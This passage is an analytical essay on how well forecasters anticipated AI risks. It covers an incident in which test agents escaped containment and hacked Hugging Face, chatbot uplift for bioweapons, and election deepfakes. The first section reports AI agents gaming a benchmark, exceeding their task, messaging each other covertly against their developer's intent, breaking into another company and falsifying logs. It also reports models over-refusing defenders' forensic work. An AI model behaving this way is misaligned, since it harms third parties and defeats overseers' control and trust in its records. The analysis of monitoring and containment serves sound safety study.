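The agent seemed to be running on software made for security research, which a company testing its own model would use. This suggested that the attacker might not be a criminal, but a criminal could have used the same software. Hugging Face's chief executive later called the incident possibly the first of its kind, and it would be harsh to blame the company for failing to guess the truth without a precedent. Still, it considered too few explanations. Forecasters can use evidence only to shift their confidence among the explanations they have considered, and Hugging Face had not considered that a developer's own model might have escaped from a test.

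### The second account

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had never meant to release. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. Without being told to, the agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they guessed might have material about the benchmark.

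OpenAI had not suspected itself either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk the company gave in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it had itself been one of the victims. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because of the intrusion, and OpenAI then realized that the two incidents were the same.

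OpenAI is easier to fault than Hugging Face because it had seen much more. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with others without permission, and that agents were reaching the internet. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security team treated this as an outage with an underlying security hole. It closed the hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages. The repair would have been sensible for a software fault, but it left in place agents that would look for another one. OpenAI says the people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were.

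The mistaken attribution could have had serious consequences. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, which he thought would have caused an international crisis. Until 21 July, the public evidence would also have been consistent with a Chinese company's model.

The correct attribution also led to the discovery of more cases. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, report that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test records, and it found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic already had the records but searched them for break-ins only once it knew that such break-ins could happen.

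### What the agents were after

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, which Schneier quotes at length. The company had recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July and believed that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by stealing the test solutions. The only customer content the agent had opened was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. OpenAI had given the same motive on 21 July.

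A month later, three outside investigators reported that hundreds of agents had taken part in the attack, which Hugging Face's timeline had attributed to "the agent". Two of the investigators came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI reviewing more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of the unreleased model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

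By this account, most of the agents hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They could already produce the answers, because within about four hours of making contact they had worked out how ExploitGym generates the code that proves a task complete. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the code and would fail them for cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so the agents could have passed by submitting it on the first night, and nothing at Hugging Face could have raised their scores.

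METR's account has the better evidence. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the files the agents opened, which would have interested an agent looking for either solutions or clues about scoring. METR's account draws on transcripts of what the agents wrote as they decided. However, the transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found it often unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face's interpretation was also partly right. The summary of findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the search for solutions among the less common reasons for joining.

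The difference matters for prevention, because a company could have stopped agents that were only looking for answers by hiding the answers better. OpenAI's figures suggest that impossible tasks were a larger part of the problem. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not finish a task honestly kept looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI now plans to reward models more often for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping.

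Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means that an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In an example from a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. The useful precedent for the incident therefore came from research on how AI systems learn, not from the history of break-ins. Someone reasoning from the boat-racing example would have expected agents to cheat on an impossible test, though perhaps not to break into another company to do it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, acknowledged her own surprise in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

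### Was it an ordinary attack run faster?

Many security professionals thought the incident less novel than the headlines implied. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that any defender would recognize a chain of exposed credentials and unknown flaws that ends in a company's database. It says that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but that the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating whatever runs untrusted code and watching the accounts that machines use. The center also advised readers to treat the disclosures as marketing until somebody independent confirmed them. That was fair in July, but METR's investigation has since confirmed the central facts.

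SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* describes a panel of security specialists held on 28 July. One panelist, Joshua Wright, found no new technique in the attack and rated the agents well below the best human attackers, partly because they kept repeating themselves. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 logged actions failed, which supports Wright's assessment.

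The recovered actions span about 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds, which a few people working in shifts could keep up. The pace was uneven and the logs are incomplete, so the agents were much faster at their peak. According to OpenAI, they went from a first foothold to control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. But persistence seems to have mattered at least as much as speed, because few human teams would carry on through so many failures.

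A large enough number of attempts can defeat a defense that used to be adequate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt on a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Somebody who gives up after 50 attempts gets in with a probability of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 5%

A group of agents that makes 5,000 attempts gets in with a probability of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99%

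The technique is the same in both cases. Agents can also learn from each failure, which should improve their odds further.

CyberScoop's *What the Hugging Face breach reveals about defense* makes a similar point about persistence, but it goes too far in adding that every capability the attack required had existed a year earlier. The agents found and used several previously unknown flaws, and as recently as that spring a leading model had almost always failed when Anthropic asked it to build working exploits.

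Another panelist, Rich Mogull, considered swarming the one new behavior. Human attackers also work in teams, but nobody assembled this one, according to METR's report. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others knowingly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Describing the agents as faster attackers leaves out that they organized themselves.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* offers a better precedent for the intrusion than a criminal break-in. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program meant only to measure the network, and it halted thousands of computers. In both cases an experiment escaped and harmed strangers, and defenders got a warning before somebody did the same thing on purpose. But Morris's program could use only the methods he had written into it, while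 OpenAI's agents found new ones after the repairs of early July.

### Which defenses worked

Much of the old advice still worked. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its software flagged unusual activity, and it shut the agents out on 13 July by revoking credentials and rebuilding machines, as it would have for a human intruder. The SANS panel recommended planting fake credentials that set off an alarm when any intruder, human or AI, tries them. Hugging Face was also lucky. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had already stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

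Defenses that rely on an attacker getting tired did badly. According to CyberScoop, so did defenses that approve actions one at a time, since an agent can build an attack out of steps that each look harmless. A post-mortem that the SANS Institute helped write recommends giving named people the authority in advance to shut agents down, because a swarm can do a great deal of damage in the time managers take to arrange a meeting.

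A safeguard on commercial AI models hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face submitted the attack logs to Anthropic's models for analysis, the models refused much of the work, because their filters treated anyone handling attack code as a likely attacker, including investigators. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The attacking agents were not held back in this way, because their refusals had been turned down for the test.

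Investigators may also have to check records more carefully. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified the recorded result of some command. All the cases it found were small trials, apparently aimed at the scorer and not at people, but investigators would normally trust a company's own test logs after a breach.

The most promising remedies have no equivalent in ordinary break-ins, because they work on the intruder itself. OpenAI found that its software for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had not been running on these tests. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, they were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. This supports the Internet Storm Center's point that the test did not represent normal use. However,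 both results come from OpenAI's own checks after the fact, and neither remedy is available to a company whose attacker runs its own model.

Ciaran Martin, also on the SANS panel, called the incident a "testing and containment failure" and said that the model had not gone rogue but had done what it was told. He was right about the failure, but METR's report, which he could not have seen in July, contradicts his account of the model's behavior. The instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw, and agents recognized that the attack was outside their task before joining it, while a few refused to join. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but the containment failure does not explain why so many agents went ahead.

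A normal breach report explains how the intruder got in, but it would not explain why the AI models involved behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks investigators need, including the ability to run the models and search their training data. METR's own investigators could not run the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI's analysis found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it.

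### Whose intent?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authorization. Cohen and colleagues point out that Congress wrote it with humans in mind, and that no court has decided how to apply it when an AI system breaks in. In this case, one agent seemed to know that it lacked authorization, writing, "This is arguably unauthorized." But an agent cannot stand trial, and the people at OpenAI, who can, did not know about the intrusion until it was over.

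Cohen and colleagues think a clause about recklessness avoids this problem. As they quote it, though, the clause applies to somebody who intentionally enters a computer and recklessly causes damage, so it still requires intentional entry. They also cite Morris's conviction, and Schneier asked how OpenAI's case was any different. One difference is that Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI set its agents to attack test programs.

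The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now". British law may have a similar gap. Britain's 1990 computer misuse law may not cover negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether doing so should be an offense.

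Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, but California did on 16 November. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). This approach avoids the problem of intent by focusing on what the company did, so an old legal category may serve well here. The attorney general counted the attack among "80 known incidents", and OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

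OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" in July, but an unprecedented incident can still be foreseeable. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalls that AI safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years, and that many people had dismissed the warnings as alarmist. Those general warnings may not persuade a court that the incident was foreseeable, but it is harder to dismiss the fact that OpenAI's own staff saw agents reaching the internet in May.

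## Biological weapons: comparing chatbots with search engines

Security analysts can learn from thousands of break-ins, but biological attacks are very rare. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon. At least half of those 36 killed nobody. With so few cases to study, people assessing whether chatbots made such attacks easier compared chatbots with a familiar tool, the search engine. The reasoning was that a chatbot adds no danger if it only repeats what a search engine can find.

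*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it by randomly giving some people the AI system and comparing their results with everyone else's. The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is what the others are allowed to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of people can do a task unaided, 10 percent can do it with a search engine, and 12 percent can do it with a search engine and a chatbot. People with both tools succeed six times as often as people with no help, but only 1.2 times as often as people with just a search engine.

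The internet is the sensible baseline for a chatbot that supplies information, but a chatbot that explains why an experiment failed is better compared with an experienced colleague, whom most would-be attackers don't have. The internet baseline is also changing, because search engines now include AI-written answers. Researchers who want to know what AI has added since 2022 have to block those answers for the comparison group. Otherwise, each new model may show little uplift over the last one even as the total uplift since 2022 grows.

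### Two studies from January 2024

Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played attackers in one of four scenarios. In each scenario one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. After seven weeks the teams handed in written plans. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), once for biology and once for operations, and the final score was the geometric mean:

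viability = √(biology × operations)

This penalizes lopsided plans, so a plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a 3 instead of the 5 it would get from an ordinary average.

Plans averaged 3.52 without a language model and 3.30 with one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet help much with planning an attack, and that their troubling answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet".

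The published scores imply a 95 percent range for the models' true effect from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, so its high p-value does not prove that the models made no difference. But it is good evidence against a large benefit, because a gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan's score only to 4.3, and the experts' "satisfactory" range began at 7.

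The study also tested the models with their safeguards on. One model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet. A team's members also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues gave models to three additional teams with unusual backgrounds. Two of these teams knew little about biology or language models, and they scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and scored highest, but judging from its chat logs, it seems to have done well by reading scientific papers.

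OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

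Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI had made many comparisons. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look impressive by luck, so they require stronger evidence for each. OpenAI noted that the gain in accuracy would have been significant by the usual standard if OpenAI had measured only total accuracy. It added that this kind of correction protects against false alarms, but in a test meant as an early warning, missing a real danger may be far worse.

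OpenAI had not expected dangerous information to be so easy to find online. Since attacks were still rare, it reasoned that would-be attackers more likely lacked expertise or access to a laboratory than information. This argument is separate from the search engine comparison, though people often make the two together. If information is not what stops attackers, a chatbot could offer much more than a search engine and still add little danger.

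In March, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive. That was right, but the comparison still fairly described the models of 2023. Mouton and colleagues had written that their result might not hold for future models, so anyone who cited it for later models was ignoring that caveat.

### Expert advice on failed experiments

A search engine finds documents, but it cannot examine a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from 2025, measures how well a model gives this kind of practical help. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, 172 of which involve images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

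Human experts answered only 21.1 percent of the text-only questions correctly, but the scoring is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person must identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get a question with seven statements completely right only about 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷).

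OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. This is the strongest evidence against the search engine comparison, because the virologists could use search engines and any other resource except language models and colleagues. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. If the answers had been easy to look up, many more of the virologists would have found them.

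The result also surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey, published in July 2025, of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top general forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts were asked to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. The forecasters missed this break, much as they underestimated other benchmark scores.

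Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold, but few people probably believed this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts and again got a median of 0.3 percent for 2028, using a slightly broader definition of disaster. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but it suggests that people find a test score more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has happened.

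Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found in its own trials that Claude Opus 4 made novices notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's high-risk tier, and OpenAI stepped up its testing.

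The companies made these decisions as precautions, without proof of danger. A co-author of a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that companies had previously helped rule out serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Once models did better than experts, the benchmarks no longer provided that reassurance, but nobody had yet shown that a novice could turn the models' answers into laboratory work. Some researchers thought the evidence was already sufficient. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide a motivated person towards a weapon.

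### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest test of that question ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks, three of them core, that stand in for producing a virus. They got safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to use. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off.

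Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues had asked people to predict them:

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

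The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Together with the earlier survey, the results suggest that forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how well people using it would do in a laboratory.

The trial had too few successes to measure the effect of AI precisely. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. But the trial rules out the success rate that most respondents expected. Only four people in the AI group succeeded, whereas a 27 percent success rate would have meant about 21.

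On finer measures, AI seemed to help a little. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group completed 21 of them at a higher rate. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

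Zhang and colleagues tested tasks done entirely on a computer and got a very different result. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95 percent range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The multiple is large partly because the novices without AI did so badly. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the accuracies as 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. The ratio of those two figures is not quite 4.16, but by those figures most answers were wrong even with AI. The sample was also small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

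The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. The novices apparently asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers, which may also have happened in the laboratory. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

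*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. Some readers thought the laboratory trial confirmed that a lack of it stops novices, whatever a chatbot tells them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this explanation by going back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

They looked at a core task that began with a choice of components and a method, which participants could make at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got this far chose the right components. Only 12 of those 56, or 21 percent, completed the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used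 both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 percent. Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had made choices that could not have worked however skilled they were.

Rodriguez and colleagues trace much of this to bad advice from the models, and add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. But people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, so the others might not have reached 41 percent even with good advice. Participants without AI also requested the right materials about as often, which suggests that the models neither helped nor hurt at this step. Still, better models can fix bad advice much more easily than poor manual skill. The trial may therefore be weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 than about those of mid-2025,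 just as the 2024 studies were weak evidence about o3.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A person can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. Thousands of students learn laboratory skills every year, as the paper points out, but most of them have teachers. The trial provides better support, because its designers had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, yet 55 percent of the people without AI managed it.

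If this is right, the harder part of tacit knowledge is expert judgment, and models do well at something close to that on the Virology Capabilities Test. But a model that can answer an expert's question may not be able to help a novice whose experiment is failing. Experts wrote the test's questions and included the relevant details, while a novice may not notice the problem.

SecureBio researchers contributed to much of the more worrying evidence, including the comparison of o3 with the experts' forecasts, Zhang and colleagues' study and both of these essays. The findings are therefore less independent than a list of titles suggests, though that does not make them wrong. The laboratory trial may have been biased in the other direction, because the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund it. Hong and colleagues limited that risk by registering their main measure in advance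 and not telling the assessors which participants had used AI.

### What remains of the comparison

The claim that a chatbot offers nothing beyond a search engine has proved wrong for expert troubleshooting. The argument that information alone does not get a novice through the laboratory work has held up better so far. The METR post concludes that the risk from mid-2025 models was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but warns that the trial may understate what people can do with practice. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

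Forecasters changed their estimates only slightly after learning the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They expected 7 percent of an AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts look low if bad advice caused as many failures as Rodriguez and colleagues think, and repeating the trial would be the best way to find out.

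Recent assessments are also mixed. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains have come mostly on the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real-world risk. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that models were better at answering biology questions but still had difficulty completing a whole design task.

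This leaves open what AI does for people who already have training. The September review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognize bad answers. That month Anthropic described five worrying cases in which people had used Claude for biological research. The users were scientists, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. The trial gives little reassurance about scientists, because they already have the laboratory skills that most of the novices lacked.

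## Election deepfakes and radiologists: predicted breaks that did not come

Most people who forecast the 2025 laboratory trial expected AI to help novices far more than it did. Few people outside biosecurity heard that false alarm, but two others reached a much wider public. Officials and experts warned that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections, and in 2016 one of the most respected scientists in AI said that people should stop training radiologists.

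A forecast that fails by its date may be wrong or just early. It is early if the process behind it is under way but slower than expected, and wrong if that process does not lead to the predicted result. Any forecaster can claim to have been early, so the claim means little unless they can say what we should see in the meantime.

### The warnings about 2024

A *deepfake* is an image, recording or video in which AI makes somebody appear to do or say something they did not. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press. In August 2024 the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation "will definitely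 impact the 2024 election", though nobody knew by how much (Farid and McIsaac 2024, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*).

Farid's forecast was almost certain to come true, since one misled voter would be enough, and Jourová spoke only of what could happen. Strictly speaking, the outcome refuted neither of them. But comparing something to an atomic bomb suggests that the speaker expects a large effect, and researchers who looked for one did not find it.

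Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, up to 20,000 voters got a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the political consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The case stood out partly because nobody repeated it, although it had looked like the first of many attacks.

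### What the counts found

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a copy of his own voice to read out typed messages. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

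They also cited a count of false claims about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI content. In one cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

The cost estimates show that no single fake needed AI, but making thousands would be much cheaper with it. Without AI, 1,000 recordings would cost $300,000 at $300 each, compared with $1,000 at the magician's price of $1 each. If the danger was volume, AI had changed a great deal, and a sceptic needs a separate reason to think that volume does not matter.

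In May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported signs of AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It then studied that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections and found no meaningful effect on the results (IET (2024)). The American campaign had far more viral AI disinformation, but the institute called the amount "relatively moderate", as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes.

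Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that there was no conclusive evidence that deepfakes had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. There was little AI disinformation compared with the false statements that politicians and influencers made themselves, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. AI did not drive two of the most prominent false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign, which were about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to hurricanes.

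These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing. The institute also inferred the effect on election results from how much content spread and who saw it, rather than from votes. The evidence rules out a flood of fakes that decided elections, but not a small effect in a close race. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, a paper for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) described AI disinformation as less common and less effective than widely expected, which is about right.

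### Demand and attention

Some researchers had expected this. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued before the elections, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because a shortage of false content had never limited its spread.

AI makes false content cheaper to produce, so there will be more of it. But more will spread only if false content was scarce before, or if people wanted more than they could find. Neither was true, because false stories were already free and plentiful, and many went unread. The average internet user sees very few of them, while a small group of highly active users, often strong partisans who distrust institutions, reads most of them. AI does not make that group larger or give its members more time to read, so new fakes compete mainly with older ones for the same readers.

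Simon and colleagues also responded to worries that AI would make fakes more convincing and tailor messages to each reader. They argued that people see so much more reliable content than false content that AI would have to increase the appeal of false content by 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance toward false content. On tailored messages, they replied that somebody still has to pay to reach the reader, and that tailored political advertising has had small effects at best.

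The argument works best for online content, where people choose what to read, and less well for phone calls, which reach people who never went looking for them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies. Stockwell adds that local elections may be more vulnerable, since voters' opinions of the candidates are less fixed and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

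Propagandists can also get around the limit on attention by placing stories in outlets that already have readers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Publication isn't evidence that the stories changed anyone's mind, but the operation is closer to what people feared than most of the 78 cases were.

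### The elections of 2025 and 2026

After 2024, people who had warned about election deepfakes could say that they were early. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, described how misuse had broadened in 2025 to include financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and attacks that feed false material to chatbots. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (October 2026) recalled that 2024 was "supposed to be" the first AI election and repeated the warning for the US midterms that November.

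The 2026 midterms were a useful test because campaigns used far more AI than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, looked for political ads made or altered with AI by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and checking ads by eye. It had found 33 such ads by May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by September, with almost $80 million. These figures are undercounts, and 69 percent of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, put the total at $137 million by late October. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put it at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000.

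About 90 percent of the AI-generated political ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

An election result is a crude measure of how well advertising works. Parties lose for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. Most of the ads were also open campaigning, so the result is better evidence about persuasion than about secret fraud. Still, one side bought almost all the AI advertising and greatly increased its spending on it, and any advantage was too small to be obvious in the results. The campaigns had paid for an audience, so a lack of attention can't fully explain this. The simplest explanation is that political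 advertising of any kind changes few votes.

The forecast that deepfakes would decide national elections is better described as wrong than early, because the supply of deepfakes grew enormously and the predicted effect did not grow with it. Kapoor and Narayanan had rejected the idea that it was only a matter of time, and events in 2026 support them.

The forecast may still have been early rather than wrong. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI, and AI companies can use the data they gathered in 2026 to aim future ads at very narrow audiences (Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*). A campaign could test this by showing one random group of voters an AI ad and another a conventional ad with the same message, and repeating the experiment at each election. The forecast was early if the AI ad's advantage grew as the tools improved, and wrong if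 the two ads kept performing about equally well. For fakes like the Biden call, researchers could compare turnout among people who got the call with turnout among similar people who did not.

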